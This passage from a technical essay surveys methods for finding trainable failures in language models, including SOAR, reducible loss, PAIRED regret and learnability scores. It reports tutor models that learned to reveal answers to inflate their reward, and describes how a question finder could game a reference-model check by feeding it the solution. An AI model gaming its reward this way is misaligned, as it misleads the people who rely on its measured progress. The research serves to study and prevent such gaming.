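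A finder can count both kinds of failure as problem spots and still use the distinction to put the repairs that need little training first. But EDL doesn't measure whether the model learned the right thing. The three rules that beat the numerical reasoning test would produce a sizeable EDL, and so would an answer key that consistently and wrongly adds successive discounts together. The theory also covers only training on given answers, and Donoway and colleagues leave its extension to reinforcement learning for later work.

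### A teacher rewarded for its student's progress

A brief GRPO run can't distinguish the competition problem from the hash, because the actor fails every attempt at both. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could get past this obstacle by writing its own easier problems. Its system, SOAR, rewards a finder for measured improvement.

SOAR starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. One is the teacher and the other the student. The hard problems come from three collections of competition mathematics, MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench, and are those that the model failed in all 128 attempts. The experimenters put half of each collection aside for the final test. The teacher never sees a hard problem. Each round works as follows:

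1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions, each with an answer.
2. For each set, several copies of the student train on the questions for 10 short steps of reinforcement learning.
3. The trained students attempt a sample of 64 hard problems from the training half.
4. The teacher's reward for the set is the students' average accuracy minus the accuracy of the untrained student.
5. The teacher trains on these rewards, and the student returns to its earlier state.

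If *X* is a set of questions, *Q* is the sample of hard problems, and θ′ is the student after training on *X*, the reward is

*R*(*X*) = Acc(θ′, *Q*) − Acc(θ, *Q*)

When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and the teacher has to improve on that. This threshold is smaller than the gain from one extra correct answer out of 64, which raises accuracy by about 1.6 points, so averaging over several students was essential.

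In the final test, a fresh student trained on the hard problems and the questions that had led to these promotions. The main measure was *pass@32*, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem succeeds. Students that trained on the hard problems alone reached 9.6% on MATH. Adding the teacher's questions raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 points on HARP. Allowing four times as many attempts per problem, without any new questions, raised it by only 2.8 points on MATH. Questions written for MATH also added 6 points on OlympiadBench, which the teacher had not trained for.

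Sundaram and colleagues explain that 128 failures don't prove that a pass rate is zero, and the original model already solved about 8% of these problems at least once in 32 new attempts. The gains were also small in absolute terms. On MATH, single-attempt success rose from 0.5% to about 2%, so with a threshold of 20 points these problems would not count as a problem spot after this much training. More encouragingly, the students kept improving on the hard problems after they had finished with the teacher's questions.

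The same reward should distinguish the competition problem from the hash task. A teacher could write easy versions of the hash task with 8-bit strings, of which there are only 256, and the student could learn to try them all. But that skill would not let it find a 256-bit string, so the student's score on the original task would stay at zero and the teacher would get no reward.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a reward that took less compute and was highest for questions that the student answered correctly about half the time. These teachers' questions helped less on average, and one of the three teachers' questions led to little or no progress on any of the collections. Their questions also became repetitive. A student can answer many near-copies of one question correctly half the time, so they all earn a high reward, but training on them soon stops helping the student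 with other questions. The estimated number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 questions was 34.9 for the original model and 10.8 for these teachers. Teachers rewarded for the student's actual improvement scored 32.0 and 34.7.

Surprisingly, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the questions that had helped, it judged 63% of them well posed but only 32.8% of their solutions fully correct. One question was to find *x* in *f*(*x*) = (*x*² + 1)/(*x* − 1), with no value given for *f*(*x*), and the answer provided was 2. The teachers with the reward that took less compute had correct answers 55% of the time, yet their questions were less useful. Sundaram and colleagues infer that a question's structure and ideas matter more than its answer when a model is stuck.

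That is plausible for a model that needs practice with certain kinds of mathematics, but it is a poor reason to ignore wrong answers in general. SOAR rewards questions for improving performance on *other* problems, so a high reward doesn't show that the student ought to get the question itself right. Developers who use such questions need to check that the wrong answers haven't damaged the student's ordinary arithmetic. They should also look for existing material first, because training on the 6,750 easier problems in the standard MATH training set gave larger gains than the teacher's questions did, and 128 problems chosen at random from such collections did about as well as the full set.

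### How the measurement changes the reward

A finder rewarded for improvement will learn the easiest way to produce it, which depends on how the developers test the actor. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) studied this in *The Assistance Dilemma*, using models trained to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The tutor is rewarded for how much better the student does after a conversation. An earlier system tested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so the simplest way to raise the score was to tell the student the answer.

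Macina and colleagues made three changes. They tested the student on a new version of the problem with different numbers or a different story. They hid everything the tutor had said, so the student could use only what it had written itself. They also gave the tutor a fixed penalty for stating something false or handing over the solution. The reward depended on the share of possible improvement that the student achieved:

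gain = (*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

A student who goes from 20% to 60% and one who goes from 80% to 90% both have a gain of 0.5.

They then trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor, each without one of the changes. The student's gain was almost the same every time, between 0.23 and 0.25, but the full version gave away the solution in 31% of conversations, compared with 61% without the penalties and 47% without the new version of the problem. In a separate comparison with human teachers' replies, an automatic judge preferred the full version's reply 78% of the time, compared with 56% to 65% for the others. With the better test, giving away the answer no longer raised the tutor's score, but training didn't discourage it until the penalties also made it lower the score.

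The length of the experiment also mattered. Good teachers sometimes ask a student to work alone, which helps the student over many problems. Each conversation in the experiment covered only one problem, and the trained tutor stopped assigning independent work entirely.

The study is limited as evidence about finders. The student's parameters never changed, so "learning" meant only what it could do with its notes in context, and each version had only one training run. But the lesson carries over easily. Held-out neighbours remove the reward for questions like the calculator serial number, and leaving worked solutions out of the test prompt prevents copying. Neither measure lowers a finder's reward for returning repairable but offensive questions, so the developers have to penalise questions like these separately.

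### Memorised answers and slow lessons

The most familiar reason to distrust a brief training run is that the model may have memorised the examples. Testing on held-out neighbours is the main way to check for this, but it works only if they differ enough from the training examples. In the table-reading experiment by Gupta and colleagues, training on 100 examples with altered statements raised accuracy by 25 points on statements whose right answer had changed, when the tables came from the model's original training data. On tables from the ordinary test set, the gain was only 6 points. A developer who had checked only familiar tables would have thought the repair about four times as effective as it was. The neighbours for the ribbon questions should therefore include other objects, units and ways of asking.

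A brief run can also miss lessons that take a long time to learn. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires several pieces of knowledge, such as 20 unit conversions, where each training example covers one at random. Covering all 20 takes about 72 examples on average, because later examples mostly repeat conversions already covered. After 30 examples, the model has typically seen about 16. If the task needs all 20 at once, the model's score may have hardly improved. On some tasks, the model also shows no progress for a long time before it suddenly learns them.

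Developers are less likely to miss a small improvement if they track the loss as well as the pass rate. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01% to 1%, the loss falls from about 13.3 bits to 6.6, yet ten attempts will probably all fail before and after. A steady fall in loss on held-out neighbours is a good reason to extend the run. If neither the loss nor the pass rate improves, developers can record only that the set did not improve within this budget. If the failures have serious consequences, they should try at least one longer run before giving up.

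### Repairs that work against only one attack

Sometimes training fixes every example the finder can produce but leaves the actor just as easy to defeat in a slightly different way. In Adversarial SQuAD, one passage says that quarterback John Elway was 38 when he won Super Bowl XXXIII. A misleading sentence added at the end mentions another quarterback, Jeff Dean, and "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Models trained on such passages learned to ignore the last sentence. They did better on held-out passages with the same trick, but the training would presumably not help if the misleading sentence came first.

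In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues found the same problem when the attacker was itself a trained model. They trained opponents to defeat simulated robots in simple physical contests. Some won by behaving so strangely that the other robot fell over. Further training against one of these opponents taught the robot to resist it. But when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new opponent that could beat the retrained robot.

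The best answer is to let the finder attack the trained copy after the brief run, with the same effort as before, and measure how often it succeeds and how long it takes. Redwood did this when it timed its contractors against the retrained filter. If the finder succeeds just as quickly with a minor variation, the set was too narrow, and the developers should widen it to include both kinds of attack. If it needs a quite different attack, the first repair was real, and the new failures may be another problem spot. This answers the objection only in part, because a determined attacker may still find something the finder missed.

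### The cost of a run for every candidate

The hardest objection to answer is the amount of compute this method needs. If a finder proposes thousands of sets, it isn't practical to train on each one, let alone repeat each run to average out the noise. Sundaram and colleagues name computation as SOAR's main limitation, even though they trained each student for only a few steps. Most of their results are for a 3-billion-parameter model, but Sundaram mentions newer results with 8 billion parameters that show the same trends in *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*.

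Training a teacher may not always be worth the money. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that it added little compared with training the student alone, while adding easier variants of hard programming problems gave consistent gains. Developers can also test 50 candidate sets in one run instead of 50 by training on them all together and measuring the neighbours of each set separately. Training on one set can help or interfere with learning from another, so the most promising sets still need a run of their own.

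Some recent systems score candidate questions without training the actor on each one. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) breaks a hard problem into easier ones, puts these in the prompt with worked solutions, and checks whether a model then does better on the original. This takes much less compute than training, but it is only a rough guide because, as the tutoring study shows, a model may do better with a solution in its prompt yet learn nothing it could use without one. *Ask to Distill* (2026) has the student answer each candidate question once and scores the question by comparing a stronger model's predictions with the student's along that answer. This requires a stronger model, but no answer key or trained copy of the student.

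## Comparing the model with a better one

Developers can score thousands of candidate questions without training the actor on any of them. They give each question to the actor and to a *reference model*, and look for questions that only the reference answers correctly, since its success shows that a model can find the answer. Researchers who select training data compare the two models' losses, and researchers who train agents in simulated worlds compare their scores. Both comparisons depend heavily on the reference, because a model with more parameters or more information may succeed where the actor never could.

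### Reducible loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, began by asking which training example would most reduce the model's loss on held-out data, a question close to the definition of a problem spot. Answering it directly takes a training run for every candidate, but probability theory provides a faster method.

Let D be the examples the actor has already trained on, H the held-out examples, and (*x*, *y*) a candidate question with its answer. Write L(H | D) for the total loss on the held-out examples after training on D. For an ideal learner that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule,

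L(H | D) − L(H | D and (*x*, *y*)) = L(*y* | *x*, D) − L(*y* | *x*, D and H)

The left side is how much training on the candidate would improve the model on the held-out examples, and the right side is how much training on the held-out examples would improve it on the candidate. The two are equal because both measure the information that the candidate and the held-out examples share.

Suppose the tutor gives equal probability to two rules. Under one, February had 28 days in both 1800 and 1900, and under the other it had 29 in both. The loss on each year is ln 2, or about 0.69. Learning the answer for either year cuts the loss on the other to zero.

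The right side takes much less computation, because one reference model can score every candidate. Mindermann and colleagues simplify it further by training the reference on H alone. The result is the *reducible loss*:

reducible loss = (actor's loss on the example) − (reference's loss on the example)

Suppose the actor has a loss of 2.3 on each of two questions, which means it gives each right answer a probability of about 10%. The reference has a loss of 2.2 on the first question and 0.2 on the second (probabilities of about 11% and 82%), so the reducible losses are 0.1 and 2.1. Ranking by the actor's loss would place the two questions level, but ranking by reducible loss puts the second first, because the reference has learned to answer it.

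The reference must not have trained on the candidate. A model can memorise a wrong label, and its loss on that example is then as low as on a correctly labelled one. If the reference has trained only on other examples, it can predict the label only when the label follows a pattern found in those examples. Developers with no spare data can split the training set in half, train a reference on each half, and use each reference to score the other half.

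Real networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners, so Mindermann and colleagues checked how much their shortcuts changed the ranking of examples. On a set of handwritten digits, they started with a computationally heavy version that retrained five networks after every step. When they replaced the five networks with one, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. The correlation fell to 0.63 when they stopped updating the reference model, and to 0.51 when they also cut its size by three quarters. The practical score therefore only roughly approximates the quantity in the derivation, and the main reason to trust it is how well it worked.

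### Wrong labels, speed and later uses

The method, RHO-LOSS, draws a large random batch at each training step and trains on the 10% of examples with the highest reducible loss. In one set of experiments, the researchers randomly changed 10% of the training labels in three small-image datasets. The table shows the final accuracy on test images.

| Collection | Training on the highest losses | Random selection | Highest reducible losses |
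|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 16% | 78% | 82% |

Selecting by loss alone did even more damage here than in Hu and colleagues' noisy-label experiments. Subtracting the reference model's loss removed most of the problem, because the reference model couldn't predict the wrong labels either.

RHO-LOSS also sped up training on Clothing-1M, a set of about a million web images, many of them mislabeled. Averaged over several network designs, it matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in one-eighteenth of the steps. With one design, it reached 72% accuracy, compared with 70% for ordinary training. Computation fell by a smaller factor, 2.7, when the researchers included the training of the reference model.

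The reference for Clothing-1M was only 62% accurate, less accurate than the models it helped to train. A weak reference can still filter out wrong labels, since strong models can't predict those either. But it will also fail on some examples that the actor could learn, and reducible loss will wrongly rank those low.

The method is also weak on rare inputs, which is a more serious problem for a finder. When Mindermann and colleagues removed 94% of the pictures from 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, RHO-LOSS selected slightly fewer pictures from those classes than random selection did. This makes sense when the aim is good average accuracy, but adversarial training is partly a search for rare failures. The reference has a high loss on rare inputs because it was trained on few of them, so developers need to include plenty of the inputs they care about in the held-out data.

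Later work applied the idea to other kinds of data. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024) sped up training on captioned pictures by selecting the examples that were most learnable as a group. *Rho-1* (2024) compared losses on individual tokens, the pieces of text that a language model predicts one at a time, and trained only on those with the largest gap. A related system, DoReMi, uses the gap to decide how much text to take from each source, according to *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026).

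The speed-up hasn't always carried over to language models. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), a model trained with RHO-LOSS had a loss of 2.16 after 24 hours, compared with 2.10 for ordinary training. Scoring examples takes time that could have gone to training. That delay matters less to a finder, since the alternative is a separate training run for every candidate.

### Paying an adversary for the gap

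The comparison reward that Dennis and colleagues used to stop an adversary from walling off the goal applies the same idea to scores. They named the method PAIRED. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developers want to train, the *adversary* builds the mazes, and the *antagonist* is a second agent that attempts the same mazes. If U is an agent's score in maze *m*, the adversary's reward is

regret(*m*) = U(antagonist, *m*) − U(protagonist, *m*)

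The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this difference, while the protagonist trains to reduce it. In decision theory, *regret* is the gap between the best possible result and the result obtained, so this difference equals regret only if the antagonist plays perfectly. The adversary gets no reward for a maze that both agents solve equally well or for one that is unsolvable.

Regret is usually highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, as Jaques and Dennis explain in *PAIRED* (2021). Most environments give a higher score for reaching the goal sooner. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one, and the protagonist scores zero in both. The adversary gets a higher reward for the short maze until the protagonist learns to solve it. Then the adversary has to build something harder. A finder with this reward would tend to return the simplest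 failures first.

PAIRED's advantage in the human-designed mazes also appeared in other settings. With the hopping robot, the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible even without limits on its strength. A later version built practice websites, and agents trained on them completed 75% of a standard set of web tasks, about four times the rate of the best competing training sequence. In theory, if success always scores well above failure and some policy succeeds in every solvable maze, an agent that minimizes its largest regret will also succeed in all of them. But training may never reach that point, and PAIRED roughly matched newer methods only after the changes introduced in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023).

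Many of those newer methods estimate regret without an antagonist. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common estimates on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser sensor. One takes the robot's best score on a level so far and subtracts the score the robot currently predicts. Across 2,500 levels, this estimate did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn, which the researchers measured with a value that is highest when the robot succeeds half the time. The estimate rose slightly with the success rate, so the robot spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. The researchers suspect the robot predicted its own scores badly because it could see little of its surroundings.

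They also ranked levels by the robot's actual failure rate. This worked as well as their own method, but only when they first removed the unsolvable levels. Otherwise, the unsolvable levels ranked highest and the robot performed poorly.

### High regret with nothing left to learn

Even when regret is measured exactly, it can be high in cases where training can't reduce it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes a game with 64 levers, where the one correct lever scores 1 and any other scores −1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In others it can't, and the scores are multiplied by ten. Pulling the correct lever in these levels would score 10, but an agent that has to guess averages about −9.7. Its regret is therefore almost 20, and training can't reduce it. When the correct lever is visible, regret is never more than 2.

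A method that selected levels by their exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on levels where the correct lever was hidden. The agent learned to guess as well as possible, succeeding one time in 64, but it also failed when it could see the correct lever. A revised method trains on the levels with the highest regret for a while, then sets them aside and moves on to levels that the agent can tell apart from them. An agent trained this way solved every level where the correct lever was visible. The researchers designed this game to cause the problem, which they note has rarely mattered in earlier tests.

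The coin toss causes the same problem. For any toss, some policy names the right side and scores 1, while an actor that can only guess averages 0.5. If developers compare the actor with the best policy for each toss, its average regret stays at 0.5 however much it trains. A fair reference has only the information the actor has, so it also has to guess, and the average gap is zero.

To reduce noise, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average, which can reward the adversary for problems that neither agent can predict. If the antagonist gets four guesses at a coin toss, it has a 15/16 chance of being right at least once, while the protagonist is right half the time on average. The adversary then receives a reward of about 0.44. Comparing the two agents' averages removes this reward.

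Reducible loss is correct for coin tosses on average, but not for individual tosses. If the actor and the reference both give heads a probability of 50%, each has a loss of 0.69 and the reducible loss is zero. If the actor instead gives heads 90%, the average reducible loss rises to 0.51, which is correct because training could remove the overconfidence. But the reducible loss is 1.6 when the coin lands tails and −0.6 when it lands heads. A finder that kept only the highest-scoring tosses would therefore return only tails, and training on those would teach the actor to expect tails. To avoid this, developers should average reducible loss over a set of similar inputs and train on a random sample of the set.

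### Where a stronger teacher helps

Developers of language models often have access to a stronger model. In *distillation*, they use it as a teacher and train a *student* model to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, measured where a teacher's help makes a student more likely to succeed.

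The student had 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher had 4 billion. He and Li divided the student's solutions to mathematics problems into steps and sampled 30,000 of them. For each one, the student finished the solution 128 times from just before the step, and another 128 times after the teacher had written that step instead. If V is the share of these attempts that reached the right answer, then

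benefit = V(after the teacher's step) − V(before the step)

Because the student always finishes the solution, this measures what the help is worth to that particular student.

When the student's original solution had failed, a step from the teacher raised the student's success rate by 6.4 percentage points on average, while the student's own step lowered it by 2.1 points. When the original solution had succeeded, the student's own step raised the rate by 3.2 points and the teacher's by only 0.7. Even in failed solutions, about a quarter of the teacher's steps made success less likely. Another teacher of the same size raised the success rate in failed solutions by only 2.2 points.

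The two models' probabilities didn't predict where the teacher would help. When He and Li tried several measures based on the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the student's step or to the final answer, none had a correlation stronger than 0.08 with the benefit of replacing the step. A large gap between two models' losses may therefore reflect a difference in style that has little to do with getting the answer right.

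The teacher helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty and much less on those the student had failed in all five attempts. He and Li warn that teaching may still be useful on problems the student always fails. Suppose a solution has four steps, and the student gets each one right 10% of the time. The student then solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If the teacher supplies one correct step, that rises to about once in 1,000, but the improvement would probably not show up in 128 attempts. A student that learned all four steps would solve the problem every time.

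A failure by the teacher isn't conclusive either. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a student on problems that its teacher had solved, then measured how this changed the probability of the student's earlier attempts at problems the teacher had failed. In a final round of distillation on all the problems, they gave more weight to the attempts whose probability had risen most steadily. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 69.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 66.4% when every attempt had equal weight. On four other tests, the gains were 1.6 to 2 points. These gains are modest, but they came from changing how much the student learned from problems that a simple comparison would have thrown out.

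### What another model's success proves

A larger model's success shows that a task is possible, but not that the actor can learn it. The larger model can avoid errors that no model of the actor's size could avoid, and a model from another company may have trained on data that the developers can't get. He and Li showed how much this can matter by training three students with a mixture of distillation and reinforcement learning and measuring their average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and logic.

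| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 53.6% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 103% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 43.8% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 53.5% | 84.3% | 63.1% | 31% |

The student with the largest gap gained the least, and the student the same size as its teacher overtook that teacher. A finder that ranked these students by how far they trailed their teachers would have reversed the order of their gains. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the smaller students might have closed more of the gap with longer training.

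Developers can answer much of this objection by using a reference with the same size, design and starting parameters as the actor, plus extra training that they have the resources to repeat. If the reference succeeds on questions it hasn't trained on, then parameters that handle those questions exist, and the developers know a way to reach them. *Rho-1* uses a reference of this kind, which *ssToken* (2025) describes as the base model after further training on high-quality examples of the task.

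Research on training with human preferences also supports choosing a comparison model similar to the one being trained. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that the most useful examples differed from model to model, with more overlap within a model family than between families. Selecting examples by GPT-4's scores lowered one model's performance.

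Making such a reference takes a brief training run, but the same reference can then be used to assess many candidates. Mindermann and colleagues used a single reference for 40 training runs with five network designs. But the reference has learned only what its own training covered. If that training contained no questions about century years, the reference will make the same leap-year mistake as the actor, and the mistake will seem unfixable. Success by a reference of the same size and origin is therefore strong evidence of a problem spot, but failure is only weak evidence against one.

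### The hash and the competition problem

Comparing the actor with a reference model correctly rejects the hash question, because the actor and any reference fail equally and the gap is zero. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work on reducible loss, defines a label as noise if no model of the chosen kind could predict it even with unlimited training data. By that definition, the answer to the hash question is noise, even though checking it involves no randomness.

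A finder can defeat this test if it controls what the reference sees. For example, it can choose a string, compute its hash, and write a question that asks for the string given the hash. If it then puts the string in the reference's prompt as a "worked solution", the reference succeeds every time and the question earns the maximum reward. To prevent this, developers should give both models the same prompt, tools and computing time.

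If a reference model of the actor's size also fails every attempt at the competition problem, the developers still can't tell it apart from the hash. They can if a larger model solves it, because that shows the problem has a solution. They can then test whether the actor could learn to find it.

### When no better model exists

The developers of the strongest model have no better one to compare it with, but they can estimate how much further its loss could fall by extrapolating from the losses of existing models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimated a minimum of 0.593 bits per byte of text in one test. The best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. Comparing the two models would show only about half of DeepSeek's gap to the estimated minimum, and Kimi's developers would see no gap. The estimate is an average,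 so a finder can't use it to choose inputs.

If a smaller model answers a question that the strongest one gets wrong, the strongest model is probably not too small to learn to answer it. A specialised model can provide similar evidence in its field. Developers can also compare the actor with a version of itself that gets far more computing time per answer. If that version succeeds, the actor already has the ability, and training may teach it to reach the answer faster.

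But some fixable failures will be on questions that every available reference model also fails. The Qwen3-4B student outscored its teacher on six of the eight tests, so training can make a model better than the one it learns from. On questions that every model fails, a problem spot and an impossible task both get a comparison score of zero.

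## Success rates between never and always

A more common test uses only the actor's own attempts, without a second model. Developers sample several rollouts on a task and train on it only if some succeed and others fail. This rule speeds up reinforcement learning, but it can reject failures that are easy to fix and accept tasks on which no training would improve the actor's performance.

### The variance of a pass-or-fail reward

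Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the actor's pass rate is *p*. The average reward is then *p*. A success is 1 − *p* above the average and a failure is *p* below it, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of the actor's pass/fail results on a task is zero when the actor always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5. Researchers often call this variance the task's *learnability*, although it measures only how much the actor's results vary.

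The variance matters to GRPO because the algorithm learns only from differences within a group of attempts. All *G* attempts in a group succeed with probability *p*^*G* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. Adding these gives the chance of a group with no signal, a formula that *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses in choosing questions of suitable difficulty. The chance that a group does provide a signal is therefore

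1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Pass rate | *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance of a signal from 8 attempts | Chance of a signal from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.83 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

For a group of two, the formula gives 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *p*(1 − *p*) is half the chance that two attempts at the same task have different results.

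Developers have to work out the score for each question before they average it over a set. If the tutor always solves half the questions in a set and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 0.5, which looks ideal, but none of the questions gives GRPO a signal. If μ is the average pass rate and τ² is the variance of the pass rates between questions, the average score is

μ(1 − μ) − τ²

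Here that is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. *Goldilocks RL* avoids the error by training a second model to predict how much the rewards will vary, instead of predicting the pass rate.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, connect the score to improvement. If J is the average reward and developers move the parameters a small step β∇J in the direction that raises it, J rises by about β‖∇J‖², where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient. For algorithms that subtract the average reward but don't divide by the spread, and under some assumptions about how the tokens of an attempt are correlated,

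improvement ≈ β‖∇J‖² ≤ β × C × *p*(1 − *p*)

where C depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters. This is only an upper limit. A task with a score of zero can't improve the actor through this kind of training, but a task with a high score may improve it a lot, a little or not at all. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings describes Foster and colleagues' theory as proving that their method maximises expected improvement, which is more than an upper limit can establish.

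*MMR1* (2025) proves a lower limit on improvement that rises with the variance of the rewards, but it assumes that the gradient can't be small when the rewards vary. This assumption fails if a fresh coin toss decides each reward, because the reward then varies independently of the answer.

### Choosing problems and making new ones

LILO applies the score to an existing collection of problems. At each training step, it draws four times as many problems as it needs, samples eight attempts at each, and trains on the quarter with the highest scores. Foster and colleagues added this selection to three reinforcement learning algorithms and trained small models on competition problems (MATH), school problems (GSM8K) and a mixed collection (ORZ57K).

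| Algorithm | Training problems | Test accuracy without selection | Test accuracy with selection | Reduction in steps to reach the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

With PPO, the extra attempts lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so training that needed 2.5 times fewer steps finished in about half the time. VinePPO already samples so many attempts that the extra ones lengthened each step by only 2.5%.

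The gains in accuracy are modest. On the school problems, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and selection didn't change the ratio between the two. Foster and colleagues also tried to improve a model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. They still found plenty of high-scoring problems, but training on them hardly helped.

A fixed collection also runs out of useful problems as the actor improves. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, used programs that generate new problems and compute the answers. The settings of such a program, for example the number of dice in a probability question and the number of sides on each, define a *level*. If *s* of *n* attempts at a problem succeed, the problem's score is

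ρ = 0 if *s* = 0, and 1 − *s*/*n* otherwise

Faro and colleagues call this regret, because it is the gap between the actor's best attempt and its average one. Its expected value is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With eight attempts, this is highest at a pass rate of about 26%. The system trains mainly on levels with a high average score and occasionally tries a random level. It also makes new levels by changing one setting of an existing level, most often a level where the actor's pass rate is between 5% and 95%.

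After 500 training steps on the dice problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 71.8% accuracy on levels it had not trained on, compared with 33.3% for the best of six other methods. On three other tasks, the lead was about 4 to 6 points after 200 steps.

Faro and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find the source of the gain on the dice problems. Using the score to choose from a fixed set of levels gave 31.2%, no better than choosing at random (31.9%). Adding altered levels gave 47.1% without the score and 62.5% with it. The score was therefore useful mainly for the finder's job of deciding where to look for new problems.

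### Paying a finder for middling difficulty

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to reward the finder. A single language model both proposes and solves tasks. The reward for a proposed task is 0 if the model always or never solves it, and 1 minus the pass rate otherwise. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore gets 0.875, while one solved four times gets 0.5, so the formula favours tasks the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

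Each task involves a short Python program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of these from the others. The system gets the output by running the program, not from the proposer, so the answers are correct by construction. To exclude random programs, the system also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. If a program returns the result of one coin toss, that check alone would still pass it about half the time.

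Training this way, with no human-written questions, raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the proposer's reward contributed.

R-Zero trains a questioner and a solver against each other, and uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key because it has no program to compute the answers. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of R-Zero's keys fell from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, estimated accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the questioner became stronger.

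VisPlay rewards its questioner most when the solver is most uncertain, which is also when the solver's most common answer is least reliable. Suppose the tutor gets the ribbon question right 40% of the time, and the other 60% of the time divides 2.4 by 30 and answers 0.08. The most common answer will usually be 0.08, and training on it would strengthen the mistake. A finder rewarded for middling pass rates therefore needs a source of answers that doesn't depend on the actor.

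### Eight failures are weak evidence

An actor with a pass rate of 0.05 on a task fails eight attempts in a row 66% of the time (0.95^8). Suppose a pool contains 500 tasks with this pass rate and 500 that the actor can never solve. After eight attempts at each task, about 832 tasks have no successes, and about 332 of those (40%) are solvable. After 64 attempts at each, about 519 tasks have no successes, and only about 19 of those are solvable.

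LILO samples new attempts each time it draws a problem, so it may select a problem later even if all eight attempts fail this time. A finder that permanently deleted every problem after eight failures would lose many useful ones.

A limit on answer length can also make tasks look harder than they are, because a model may run out of space before it finishes. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, therefore allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt when they selected hard problems. With half that limit, their model had solved fewer than 50% of the problems in one standard collection within 32 attempts.

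### Partial credit

On some tasks the true pass rate is so close to zero that taking more samples isn't practical. Researchers have still trained models to solve some of these tasks by changing the reward, the prompt or the mixture of training problems.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed the reward. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model puzzles in a new programming language based on Manufactoria, a computer game about sorting robots. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept robots whose coloured tape contained a given pattern and reject the rest. The model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO made no progress.

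The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The partial scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but hardly any programs passed every test. Starting from a model trained this way, the researchers went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did. The pass rate then rose suddenly, and the final model solved nearly all the held-out puzzles.

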